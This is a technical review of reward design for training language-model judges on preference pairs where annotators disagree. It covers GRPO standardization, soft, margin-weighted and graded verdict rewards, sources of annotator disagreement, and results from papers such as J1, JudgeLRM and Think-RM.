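# Soft and margin-weighted verdict rewards for training AI judges on contested preference pairs

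## How judges are rewarded for verdicts, and what makes a pair contested

An AI judge is a language model that compares two responses to the same prompt and gives a verdict on which is better, usually after writing out some reasoning. Researchers sometimes call such a judge a generative reward model or an autorater. Developers use judges to evaluate other models and to supply the reward when training them further. Judges learn from preference pairs, each of which consists of a prompt, two responses, and one or more votes, from people or from another AI, on which response is better.

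Much of this training now uses reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at a task, and an algorithm makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. For a judge, an attempt is a piece of reasoning that ends in a verdict, and the reward depends on whether the verdict matches the recorded label. This method treats the label as correct, but people who compare AI responses often disagree, and sometimes most of them are wrong. Developers often discard these contested pairs. Other methods keep them, for instance by shrinking the reward when annotators disagree, by letting the judge call a tie or state a probability, or by allowing for wrong labels in the training objective.

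### The standard training loop

At Meta, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters as judges in *J1*. The judge reads a user's question and two responses, A and B. It is prompted to reason first and then output either "A is better" or "B is better". For each pair, the training system samples five rollouts, each containing reasoning and a verdict. The binary verdict reward gives a rollout 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 if not. The reasoning itself is not scored, and it changes only because some lines of reasoning lead to the rewarded verdict more often than others. An algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) then updates the model. Because judges often change their verdict when the two responses swap places, J1 trains on both orders of every pair. One variant gives a reward of 1 only if the judge is right in both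 orders.

J1 uses 22,000 synthetic pairs and no human votes. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the worse response is one that reaches a wrong answer. For 17,000 chat prompts, the worse response comes from a language model that distorted the user's instruction and then answered the distorted version, so it is likely to miss what the user asked. The labels are therefore close to true by construction, and a reward of 1 or 0 makes sense. After training, the 70-billion-parameter judge's accuracy rose from 65.7% to 72.9% on benchmark pairs where one response is verifiably correct, but only from 65.9% to 66.3% on pairs that real users had voted on. A ceiling on measured accuracy set by noisy human votes would produce this pattern, but the evidence is only suggestive because the smaller judge gained about four points on both.

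*Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a single reward for verdict correctness, combined with GRPO or a close relative, as the dominant approach to training judges. The reward is R = 1[c = c*], which is 1 when the verdict c equals the recorded label c* and 0 otherwise. Hong, Yu and colleagues find that it works well on objective tasks such as mathematics, where it is clear what to check, but less well on subjective ones, where the verdict depends on which criteria the judge applies and how it weighs them. Their own method, which learns from the annotators' written reasons, reached 80.5% on the chat questions of one benchmark with a 30-billion-parameter model, against 74.1% for the binary reward. Both methods scored 95.6% on mathematics. The comparison does not isolate the effect of disputed labels, since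 the two methods differ in many other ways.

### What GRPO does with the reward

GRPO first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning. Earlier algorithms trained a second model to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that model and uses the average reward of the group of rollouts as the yardstick. If a pair has G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, rollout i receives the advantage

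Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

In words: take the rollout's reward, subtract the group's average, and divide by the group's standard deviation. A positive advantage makes every token of that rollout more likely and a negative one makes every token less likely. The division is the step called standardization. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that leaves it out:

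Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)

Dr. GRPO also stops dividing by response length, which matters less here. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that the unstandardized advantage equals that of RLOO, an older method, up to a constant factor.

If four of a pair's five rollouts match the label, the mean reward is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4. Subtracting the mean gives each matching rollout an advantage of +0.2 and the other rollout −0.8. Standardization also divides by the standard deviation, which makes these +0.5 and −2. If all five match, or none does, every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from the pair at that step. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) describes a training set-up that discards such groups.

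Standardization also changes how much different pairs count. When nearly all rollouts for a pair earn the same reward, their standard deviation is small, and dividing by it inflates the update. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* calls this a question-level difficulty bias. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives its size for large groups. If the judge matches the label in a fraction q of its rollouts, GRPO gives a small improvement in q a weight of 1/√(q(1 − q)), while Dr. GRPO gives it a weight of 1. The GRPO weight is lowest, at 2, when the rollouts split evenly, and reaches about 4.6 when 95% match.

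Multiplying all the rewards in a group by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, leaves the standardized advantages unchanged, which matters for any scheme that adjusts rewards. In J1, Whitehouse and colleagues tried a negative reward for wrong verdicts instead of 0 and concluded that it slightly hurt performance. If the penalty was −1 and every rollout gave a readable verdict, the standardized advantages would have been the same in both runs. Without standardization, the same change would have doubled every advantage. Scores rose from 42.0 to 44.9 on one benchmark of 350 pairs and fell from 48.3 to 42.0 on another of 205, which looks more like variation between runs than an effect of the penalty.

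Neither formula uses the annotators' vote split. The q above describes the judge's own rollouts. A label that won three votes to two counts as 1, the same as a label that won five to none, and a judge maximizes this kind of reward by always siding with the likely majority.

### Four ways a pair becomes contested

The population preference, p, is the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers a given response of the pair. Developers can't observe p and see only a handful of votes. Agreement is the share of those votes that back the majority. It estimates p, or 1 − p if the majority prefers the other response, but with few votes it tends to overestimate. When p is one half, for example, four votes come out 3–1 or 4–0 in ten cases out of sixteen. Preference strength is how much better annotators say the preferred response is, such as slightly, clearly or much better. Strength doesn't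 always match agreement, since everyone may find A slightly better, or two camps may each find their own favourite far better.

A pair is contested when annotators disagree, when they call the difference slight, or when they probably gave a wrong label. Pairs can be contested for quite different reasons.

**Near-equal responses.** Suppose two answers to a coding request contain the same working function with different variable names. Annotators have almost no basis for choosing between them, so their votes resemble coin flips. The annotation form can add to the disagreement. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) offered no "equally good" option, to discourage annotators from avoiding a choice and make them look harder for differences. With such a form, each annotator must pick a winner even when the pair is nearly equal, and the votes may well be "slightly A, slightly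 A, slightly B".

**Differing tastes or readings of the prompt.** In these pairs, the responses clearly differ and people want different things. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response lists considerations in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. Another user writes "Pretend you are a postgresql server." One response describes itself as a robust, scalable database, while the other prints a database prompt and waits for a command. Both readings of the request are defensible. The population preference might be 0.5 or 0.8, but the minority has not made a mistake in either case.

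**Careless labels.** One response says that 17 × 24 is 408, the other says 398, and a hurried annotator picks the second. Crowd work regularly produces such votes. *SATA-BENCH* (2025), a benchmark of questions with several right answers, planted decoy options and rejected the 7.1% of submissions that chose a decoy, took under a minute or broke the rules on looking things up. In the crowd fact-checking experiments of *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), workers who answered at random caused almost all the errors in one batch. Practitioners in *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) raise a newer form of the problem, in which crowdworkers quietly pass the task to a language model.

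**Annotators can make the same errors on hard questions.** Zhang and colleagues include a prompt that asks for an algorithm to find a generator of the multiplicative group of integers modulo n. One response confidently offers the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers and does not answer the question. Annotators who don't know number theory have no easy way to notice the mistake. Shared errors can also have causes other than ignorance. *In Crowd Veritas* found that errors clustered on particular statements. In most of those cases, the workers had found a fact-checking site with the correct judgment and then changed their answer to fit their own opinion.

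A pair has a single right verdict for a judge to learn when annotators disagree because of carelessness or a shared error, but not when the responses are nearly equal or tastes differ. If the correct product in an arithmetic question is 408, for example, it is 408 however people vote. Adding votes makes the majority more reliable when the errors are careless, but less reliable when most annotators share the error. If each annotator is right with probability a, independently of the others, a majority of three is right with probability a³ + 3a²(1 − a). For a = 0.8 that gives about 0.90, which is better than asking one person. For a = 0.4 it gives 0.35, which is worse. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that larger crowds had higher error rates in the conditions where the average annotator was usually wrong. Shared errors therefore produce wrong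 majorities, which are pairs on which most annotators prefer the worse response.

A 2–1 split can arise in any of these situations, so the votes alone do not identify the cause. A unanimous vote can also be wrong, and then the votes do not show that the pair is contested.

### How often annotators disagree

Preference datasets usually give one combined label per pair, which hides disagreement among annotators. Zhang and colleagues obtained and released the individual votes behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each judged by four annotators who could choose either response or a tie and mark a preference as slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, each judged by three to five annotators who scored the helpfulness of each response from 1 to 5. The researchers treated a one-point gap as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant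 one. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed on which response was better, excluding pairs where every vote was a tie or a slight preference.

By this count, 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. On 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one annotator on each side found their choice significantly better. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when raters always agree, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. The count leaves out pairs with only slight preferences, so it misses many near-equal responses, and the share of pairs that are contested in the wider sense must be higher.

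To find out why people disagreed, the team built a list of causes from 100 diverging pairs per dataset. Three authors then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset with these causes, and a pair could have more than one.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear task | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
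| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Two refusals that differ in manner | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual preferences influence over 75% of disagreements, and that treating dissent as noise is a mistake. The point about taste seems sound. The case against noise is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers inferred causes by reading the responses, which can't show whether an annotator clicked carelessly. Two responses can differ in length, for example, even though the annotators split because one of them wasn't paying attention. The last row is the most relevant to wrong labels. A factual or similar error was part of what annotators disagreed about in roughly one in seven disputed pairs in one dataset and one in four in the other.

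The same study gave these pairs to an off-the-shelf judge with a standard evaluation prompt that allowed ties. On MultiPref, the judge named a winner in 73.8% of the diverging pairs and 73.1% of the pairs with high agreement. On HelpSteer2, it named a winner in 57.3% of the diverging pairs and 64.6% of the high-agreement pairs. Conventional reward models give each response a single score, and the gap between the two scores was no better than chance at identifying diverging pairs. Models that predicted a spread of scores did beat chance, so the text of a pair contains some information about whether people will disagree over it. The best of these models also picked the preferred response about as accurately as the conventional ones.

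*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a human-labelled dataset that Hong and colleagues used to train their judges, removes some of the disagreement between annotators before publishing its labels. Three to five annotators rated each of its more than 40,000 pairs from −3 (Response 1 is much better) to 3 (Response 2 is much better), with no zero, or marked neither response as valid. The team removed every pair with a "neither" vote and, for each remaining pair, kept the three votes closest to one another. If those three lay more than two points apart, the team excluded the pair. Otherwise, it averaged them and rounded to the nearest whole number. Pairs that rounded to 0 stayed in the release, but the team did not train reward models on them.

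After these steps kappa is 0.89, but the filtering accounts for some of that agreement. In the predecessor, HelpSteer2-Preference, which followed almost the same procedure, kappa was 0.49 on the raw votes. It rose to 0.84 after the team kept only the three closest votes per task and dropped the 10% of tasks whose votes were too spread out, and to 0.88 after it also dropped the 22% of remaining pairs whose votes averaged near zero. Keeping the three closest votes can also hide a disagreement while leaving the pair in the data. Votes of −3, −3, 1, 2 and 2 would reduce to 1, 2 and 2, and the pair would enter training as a clear win for Response 2, even though two of the five annotators had found it much worse.

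Filtering removes pairs or votes until the remaining labels look reliable. This suits a binary reward, which needs one label per pair. The HelpSteer teams did not want to train on pairs whose true preference they could not estimate with confidence, and Hong and colleagues likewise dropped the pairs that rounded to 0 before training their judges. The cut-off is a judgment call. *HelpSteer2* (2024) describes its two-point threshold as a balance between keeping data and limiting noise, and acknowledges that annotators can disagree for legitimate, subjective reasons. The discarded pairs include requests that people read in different ways and questions that annotators find hard, and a judge will see plenty of both in use. Whether a judge can learn from such pairs without also learning their wrong labels is an empirical question.

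## What a right-or-wrong reward teaches on a contested pair

Take a pair on which a randomly chosen annotator prefers response A with probability p, and suppose the recorded label is one such annotator's vote. The judge gives verdict A in a share q of its rollouts. It earns 1 if it and the annotator both choose A, which happens with probability qp, or if both choose B, which happens with probability (1 − q)(1 − p). Its expected reward is therefore

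E[R] = qp + (1 − q)(1 − p) = (1 − p) + q(2p − 1)

Training can change q but not p, and the expected reward is linear in q with slope 2p − 1. If p is above one half, the best q is 1. If p is below one half, the best q is 0. At an exact tie, the choice of q makes no difference. When annotators split 80 to 20, a judge that copies the split earns 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 on average, while a judge that always gives verdict A earns 0.80. At 51 to 49 the figures are 0.5002 and 0.51, so always siding with the majority still earns slightly more.

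The size of p does affect how strongly the reward pushes the judge toward A. The slope is 0.02 at 51% and 0.98 at 99%, so a short training run may leave the judge undecided on the closer pair. Even this difference disappears if developers record the majority's choice as the label, because the label is then always A and the expected reward is q for both pairs.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proves the corresponding result for evaluation, that a judge scored by how many annotators it agrees with does best by predicting the majority vote. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls training with a right-or-wrong reward mode-seeking, the mode being the most common answer. *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (Feng, He and colleagues, 2026) objects that such training treats a preference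 as if it were a checkable answer and so ignores the probabilities behind it.

### Paying for agreement instead of one vote

The soft reward, an obvious fix, does not change which verdict is best. It equals the share of annotators who agree with the judge's verdict. The reward is therefore p for verdict A and 1 − p for verdict B, so the expected reward is still qp + (1 − q)(1 − p).

The soft reward removes the noise that comes from using a single random vote. With a single vote, the reward for verdict A is 1 higher than the reward for verdict B if the vote is for A, and 1 lower if it is for B. On a 60–40 pair, this difference averages 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.98, about five times the mean. With the soft reward, the difference is always 0.2.

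Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, prove the equivalence for a different task, training a model to recommend films from Reddit threads with several replies. If the scale of the update is fixed, averaging the reward over all replies leaves the expected update unchanged and can only lower its variance. When they instead scored each list of recommendations against one randomly drawn reply, the draw accounted for 85% of the variance in the advantages. Averaging the advantages over all replies raised recall by 0.93 percentage points. Part of that benefit may not carry over to judges. The film model learned nothing from over half of the groups because no list matched the drawn reply better than the others, whereas a judge's two opposite verdicts earn different rewards whichever vote is drawn.

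GRPO's standardization violates the condition about scale. When the votes split three to two, the soft rewards are 0.6 and 0.4, and standardization turns them into the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0. If the reward instead comes from a single sampled vote, a minority vote reverses every advantage in the group, so the average update is only a fifth as large as with soft rewards. A soft reward under standard GRPO can therefore push the judge harder towards the majority on a close pair than single votes would.

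Reducing label noise does not always improve training. In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) trained image classifiers on annotators' votes, using either the vote shares or a fresh vote drawn for each image on every pass through the data. With only five votes per image, training on drawn votes gave predictions closer to the full distribution of annotators' answers than training on the shares did. Their training loss, cross-entropy, is lowest when predictions match the vote shares, so the collapse onto the majority comes from the linear reward and not from sampling votes.

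### False certainty and repeated error

People often confuse false certainty in such judges with repeated error. A judge shows false certainty when it gives the same verdict in every rollout even though people are split, so its output doesn't distinguish a 55–45 preference from a unanimous one. It repeats an error when it has learned to prefer the worse response and does so as consistently as it gives correct verdicts.

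Near-equal responses and differing tastes cause false certainty. If 55% of people prefer the short answer about necklaces, a judge that picks it errs only if it treats the matter as settled. Shared mistakes cause repeated error. If 70% of annotators wrongly prefer the Sieve of Eratosthenes response, the reward drives the judge towards it in every rollout, and so does a soft reward. Even a judge that reported the split perfectly would put 70% on the wrong response, so wrong majorities need a different remedy from false certainty.

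A right-or-wrong reward can still teach a judge the right answer when some labels are careless. If each annotator picks the wrong product for 17 × 24 with probability 0.2, the slope towards the right answer is 0.6. Although the pull towards the majority label creates false certainty on matters of taste, it corrects scattered mistakes on matters of fact.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) offers some evidence that scattered errors do little damage. On problems with known answers, it compares the update from each of several imperfect rewards with the update from correct labels, using a cosine that equals 1 when the two point the same way. Rewarding agreement with the model's own majority answer gave the wrong reward to 7.5% of responses, yet the cosine was 0.997. The alignment of errors across problems seemed to matter as well as their number. One reward was wrong for 23.3% of responses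 and reached 0.975, while another was wrong for 18.9% but had errors about four times as aligned, and reached 0.961. Those two confidence intervals overlap, and the votes came from a model instead of people. Still, the pattern fits the worry about shared human errors, which may well point the same way on many pairs.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, show how easily labelling errors and legitimate disagreement can be confused. They contrast a response that books a meeting at the wrong hour with a pair in which one response offers practical help and the other empathy. They consider both responses in the second pair appropriate, but their model assigns every example a true preference, so a vote for empathy counts as a corrupted label if the true preference is for practical help. Assuming a true preference makes sense for the meeting but seems wrong for the second pair, unless someone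 has decided in advance which quality should be preferred. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) distinguishes the cases more carefully, matching consensus labels to questions with one answer and distributions of labels to questions on which annotators differ in stable ways. In the dataset of sentence pairs it analyses, stable differences between annotators explain more of the disagreement than item difficulty does.

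A judge can also be confidently wrong even when all its training labels are correct. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) points out that a right-or-wrong reward encourages overconfident guessing, since a lucky guess gets the same reward as a known answer. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, report that training on correctness makes models overconfident in their wrong answers to mathematics and coding problems. Measuring this overconfidence does not reveal false certainty about a split. A judge that names the majority's choice with 100% confidence on a 60–40 pair is always right about the majority label, so its calibration looks perfect.

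### When each pair has one label

The derivation above applies to a judge trained on many votes for the same pair. But most datasets have only one label per pair, and the judge sees that same label on every pass. For that pair alone, the best policy is to repeat the label. If the label is a single vote and p is 0.6, the label records the minority's choice 40% of the time.

The judge can learn about p only from pairs that resemble each other. Suppose 100 pairs each set a short answer against a long one, and 60 of the labels favour the short answer. A judge that responds only to length will learn to pick the short answer every time, but one that can tell the pairs apart can earn more reward by memorising each label, including the 40 that favour the long answer. On the first pass through the data it has no labels to remember, so only shared features help, but memorising earns more reward with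 each further pass.

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's image experiments illustrate the danger. They scored how well the classifier predicted the annotators' votes, where lower is better. The score was 0.503 when they drew a new vote for each image on every pass, and it rose to 0.546, 0.605 and 0.669 when they kept the same vote for 5, 10 and 50 passes. These were small networks trained from scratch for 200 passes, so the results are weak evidence of how fast a large judge would memorize, but keeping votes longer worsened the score in all five repetitions.

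Single labels can still be useful. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) shows that few votes per pair add an error that no model can remove, but that fitting those votes is still a sound way to approach the true shares. Li, Li and colleagues trained a judge with 9 billion parameters on 50,000 pairs with one vote each, using a reward for accurate probabilities. Its mean squared error, measured against the average of ten votes, was 0.076, compared with 0.107 for the untrained model when it reasoned first. The votes came from another language model playing different personas, which may be easier to predict than people. With a binary verdict reward on the same data, the judge would have used whatever it learned about p only to choose a side.

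### Does training for correct answers harm a model's picture of disagreement?

Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, ran the broadest test. They compared DeepSeek's R1 series, reasoning models whose abilities come from reinforcement learning on checkable answers, with ordinary instruction-tuned models built on the same base models. The models ranged from 8 to 671 billion parameters. The five datasets covered hate speech, three kinds of emotion in online posts, and the HelpSteer2 preference pairs. In the main comparisons, each model estimated the proportion of annotators who would give a particular label.

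The team measured the average absolute gap between the stated proportion and the real one. They also measured the correlation between predicted and actual variance, p(1 − p), which shows how well a model predicts where people will disagree. They tested the models on 1,000 random examples per dataset and on 200 examples where the minority made up between a third and a half of the annotators.

On the divisive examples, the R1 models had the smaller gap in only 18% of the controlled comparisons. On HelpSteer2, with no worked examples in the prompt, their average gap was 0.240, compared with 0.202 for ordinary models that reasoned first and 0.272 for ordinary models that answered at once. On all five datasets, with or without worked examples, the R1 models did worse than ordinary models that reasoned first when results were averaged over model sizes, so reasoning itself was not the problem. Forcing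 the R1 models to think for longer rarely helped.

Results on the random examples were mixed. The R1 models had the smaller gap in 62% of comparisons, but there was no significant difference in how well the models predicted where people would disagree. On HelpSteer2, the correlation between predicted and actual disagreement was poor for all the models, at 0.136 for the R1 models and 0.177 for ordinary models that reasoned first. On the divisive examples, a model that always answered "half" would be off by at most 0.167, a smaller error than the average for any group of language models in the study.

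Ni and colleagues also read 40 examples on which R1 and its ordinary counterpart diverged. In 85% of them, R1's response assumed that everyone would apply the annotation guidelines in the same way, while the other model's response took people's different backgrounds into account. They suggest that training on mathematics and code may be responsible, which is plausible, but the study compares finished models that differ in many aspects of their training. The smaller R1 models were trained to imitate R1's written reasoning, without reinforcement learning of their own, and none of the models was trained to match verdicts on preference pairs.

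Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct before-and-after test in *SHALA-LLM*, using reinforcement learning to make a 7-billion-parameter model put high probability on the majority label. On ChaosNLI, where 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy rose from 60.3% to 69.9%, but the distance between the model's probabilities and the annotators' votes, on a scale from 0 to 1, grew from 0.375 to 0.477. On two emotion datasets, the same training reduced that distance, from 0.640 to 0.580 and from 0.681 to 0.542. Before training, the model was much further from the annotators' votes on those datasets than on ChaosNLI, so learning the majority label may have corrected more error than it added.

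*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) asked language models questions about court opinions and let them answer "hard to say". The models were less certain on questions where the three human annotators disagreed. A judge that must choose A or B cannot answer "hard to say".

### Is the majority verdict enough?

A judge used only to pick the winner in a single choice between two responses does not need to know how people split. If everyone counts equally, the majority verdict pleases the most people, and knowing p would not change the choice.

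Model rankings lend the reply some support. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, examined the 2,885 MultiPref pairs on which two experts agreed with each other and so did two crowdworkers. The experts and the crowdworkers chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs, yet both sets of labels ranked the six models in the same order. But Jha attributes this largely to the gaps between those models. Resampling the data changed at least one model's place 28% of the time, and the estimated chance of such a change in a ranking of ten models is 86%. Because the two groups sometimes disagree, the majority label also depends on whom the developers hired.

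Counting verdicts can mislead even when every verdict matches the majority. Suppose that on 60% of prompts, 55% of people prefer model X's answer, and on the other 40% of prompts, only 5% do. X wins 60% of the verdicts, although people prefer its answers only 35% of the time overall.

Choosing among three or more responses raises a similar problem. Suppose A beats both B and C with 51% of the votes, and B beats C with 99%. Majority verdicts select A. But B has the higher Borda score, the chance of beating a randomly drawn rival, at 0.74 to A's 0.51. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that conventional reward models, under idealized conditions, rank responses by this score. People can reasonably disagree about whether A or B should win, but a judge that supplies only verdicts rules out B.

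The reply is weakest when the judge supplies rewards for training another model. A verdict alone then pushes that model as hard towards a 51% preference as towards a 99% one. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) argues that reward scores need to mean the same thing across prompts, so that about 80% of responses scored 0.8 are correct.

Rewarding a model only for matching the majority label may not be the best way to train it to predict that label. On ChaosNLI, Wu and colleagues' model reached 69.9% accuracy with the majority-label reward and 73.6% when rewarded for matching the full distribution of votes. Giving more weight to divisive examples raised accuracy further, to 76.8%. On one of the emotion datasets, the three versions were within two points of each other.

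## Rewards scaled by agreement or preference strength

A binary verdict reward treats a 3–2 vote the same as a 5–0 vote, so an obvious remedy is to give a smaller reward on the closer pair. Judges can learn from such rewards, but standard GRPO often cancels the difference when it divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards.

### Soft, margin-weighted and graded rewards

If p̂ is the share of a pair's votes that favour response A, the soft reward is

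R(A) = p̂, R(B) = 1 − p̂

A margin weight keeps the binary reward and multiplies it by a factor w, which grows with agreement or preference strength:

R(verdict) = w × 1[verdict = majority's choice], for example with w = |2p̂ − 1|

This weight is 1 for a 5–0 vote, 0.6 for 4–1 and 0.2 for 3–2. Developers who have strength ratings could instead use one third for "slightly better", two thirds for "better" and 1 for "much better".

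With w = |2p̂ − 1|, the soft reward and the margin-weighted reward train the judge identically. If the majority prefers A, the margin-weighted reward is 2p̂ − 1 for verdict A and 0 for verdict B. Adding 1 − p̂ to both gives the soft rewards, p̂ and 1 − p̂, and leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged.

A graded reward needs a richer verdict. The judge says how much better the winner is, or scores each response, and the reward falls with the distance between its rating s and the human rating s*:

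R(s) = −|s − s*|

On a scale from 1 (A much better) to 6 (B much better), a judge that answers 3 (A slightly better) when the label is 1 loses two points. The judge can mark a close call, but that doesn't always maximize its expected reward. If the label is one random annotator's rating, the expected reward is highest when the judge answers with the median rating. Suppose 55% of annotators answer 1 and 45% answer 6. The judge loses 2.25 points on average by answering 1 and 2.45 by answering 3, so it does best by calling A much better even though annotators are almost evenly split. Squaring the distance between the answer and the label would make 3 the best answer.

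All these rewards are calculated from a few votes per pair. If the population is split exactly in half, the ideal weight is 0, but the estimated weight |2p̂ − 1| averages 0.375 with five votes and 0.5 with three. Across many similar pairs, the training updates towards A and B cancel out, unless the judge memorizes individual votes.

### Origins in reward-model training

The idea comes from conventional reward models, which give each response a single score. Their usual loss, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, is −log σ(r_c − r_r), where r_c and r_r are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses and σ is the logistic function. With Llama 2 in 2023, Meta put a margin m inside it:

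Loss = −log σ(r_c − r_r − m)

The model then has to separate the two scores further when annotators saw a bigger difference. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues set m to 1, 2 or 3 according to preference strength and moved it outside the logarithm:

Loss = −m log σ(r_c − r_r)

Wang and colleagues call this the scaled Bradley-Terry loss and compare it to showing the model the stronger pairs more often. If the model already ranks a pair with m = 3 correctly by one point, the margin loss is 2.13 and the scaled loss is 0.94. If it ranks the pair the wrong way by three points, the margin loss is 6.00 and the scaled loss is 9.15. The scaled loss thus puts more weight on correcting large mistakes. They also expect it to resist labelling errors, reasoning that annotators err more often when the difference is slight.

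On RewardBench, a public test of about 3,000 preference pairs, the plain and margin losses both scored 91.5 and the scaled loss scored 92.7. When training started from a model that already predicted helpfulness ratings, the scaled loss scored 93.7 and the other two scored 93.0 and 92.7. These gains are modest, and the team chose each run's best checkpoint by its RewardBench score. When the team used the same three losses in DPO, a method that trains a chat model directly on preference pairs, the resulting models scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on one benchmark of hard prompts, with differences far smaller than the margin of error.

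In these losses, m affects the update. Reinforcement learning for judges usually uses GRPO, which removes m when it standardizes rewards.

### Judges trained with graded rewards

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeLRM*, trained Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to reason about two answers and then score each from 1 to 10. The training labels were GPT-4's scores on 100,000 examples, so there were no human votes to weigh. The reward is the sum of four terms:

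- **Format:** 1 for well-formed output, −0.5 for a score outside the scale, and −1 for severe errors.
- **Relation:** 2 if the judge's scores put the answers in the same order as GPT-4's, and −1.5 if not. A tie counts as an order of its own.
- **Absolute:** 1 if both scores match GPT-4's exactly, 0.6 if the order is right and the two scores are off by at most two points in total, and 0 otherwise.
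- **Confidence:** 0.2 if the order is right and the judge's scores lie at least as far apart as GPT-4's, and 0 otherwise.

Excluding the format component, a judge earns −1.5 for ranking a pair in the wrong order and between 2.0 and 3.2 for ranking it correctly. These amounts are the same whether GPT-4 scored the pair 9 and 2 or 7 and 6, so the reward is graded but penalises errors on close pairs as heavily as errors on clear ones. The confidence term also favours exaggerating the gap between scores. If GPT-4 gave 8 and 5, a judge that answers 8 and 4 earns 2.8, while one that answers 8 and 6 earns 2.6, although both are one point off.

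Chen and colleagues tested what the grading adds by removing the absolute and confidence terms and evaluating the 7-billion-parameter judge on about 1,000 human-labelled comparisons. F1, which combines precision and recall, fell from 75.05 to 70.36, and agreement with the labels fell from 78.28% to 75.78%. The drop in agreement is the safer guide, because F1 can change by several points when agreement doesn't. In another variant, which rewarded longer reasoning, F1 fell to 71.34 while agreement stayed at 78.28%. The grading probably helped, but it may not explain the whole drop, because the ablation removed two terms at once and exact scores also carry more information than a ranking does.

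The generative judge in HelpSteer3-Preference learned from human ratings. Wang and colleagues prompted it to reason, score the helpfulness of each response from 1 to 5, and then compare the two on the six-point scale described above. With h₁ and h₂ for its helpfulness scores, s for its comparison and asterisks for the human values, the reward for a pair is

R = −100 × I − |h₁ − h₁*| − |h₂ − h₂*| − |s − s*|

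where I is 1 if the output breaks the required format and 0 if not. The last term is milder on close pairs. When the label is 3 (Response 1 slightly better), answering 4 names the wrong winner and costs one point, the same as answering 2, which names the right winner and overstates the difference. When the label is 1, even the mildest wrong winner costs three points.

This 49-billion-parameter judge, trained on the whole dataset, scored 82.7% on RM-Bench, which tests whether a model detects subtle errors, and 75.1% on JudgeBench, which tests whether it can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. A conventional reward model trained on the same data scored 78.5% and 68.9%. The reward doesn't fully explain the judge's higher scores, because the judge started from a model already trained to reason. When the team applied the same generative training to the 70-billion-parameter model that the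 conventional reward model was built on, it scored only 72.5% and 53.4%.

Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Think-RM*, trained two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge on HelpSteer2-Preference. One version names a winner and receives the binary verdict reward. The other gives one of six verdicts, from −3 to 3 without 0, and earns

- 1 if the verdict matches the label exactly,
- 0.5 if it names the right winner with the wrong strength,
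- 0 if it names the wrong winner.

Both versions were first trained to imitate long reasoning traces from a stronger model, QwQ-32B, and then trained with GRPO using eight rollouts per pair. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each version picked the right winner.

| Test set | Binary, before GRPO | Binary, after | Six verdicts, before GRPO | Six verdicts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
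| HelpSteer2-Preference | 74.9 | 81.5 | 74.9 | 76.7 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 71.5 | 73.3 | 67.9 | 71.4 |
| RewardBench | 85.4 | 86.4 | 83.2 | 84.5 |
| RM-Bench | 75.2 | 75.1 | 72.0 | 72.4 |

The binary judge scored higher on all four test sets, but Hong and colleagues caution against comparing the two versions directly because their training sets differed. They dropped every pair on which QwQ-32B failed to match the label in ten attempts. Matching one of six verdicts is harder than matching one of two, so the six-verdict judge was left with 4,000 training pairs and the binary judge with 6,000. The gains from GRPO itself don't clearly favor either reward, since they were larger for the binary reward on the test set closest to the training data and larger for the graded reward on the other three.

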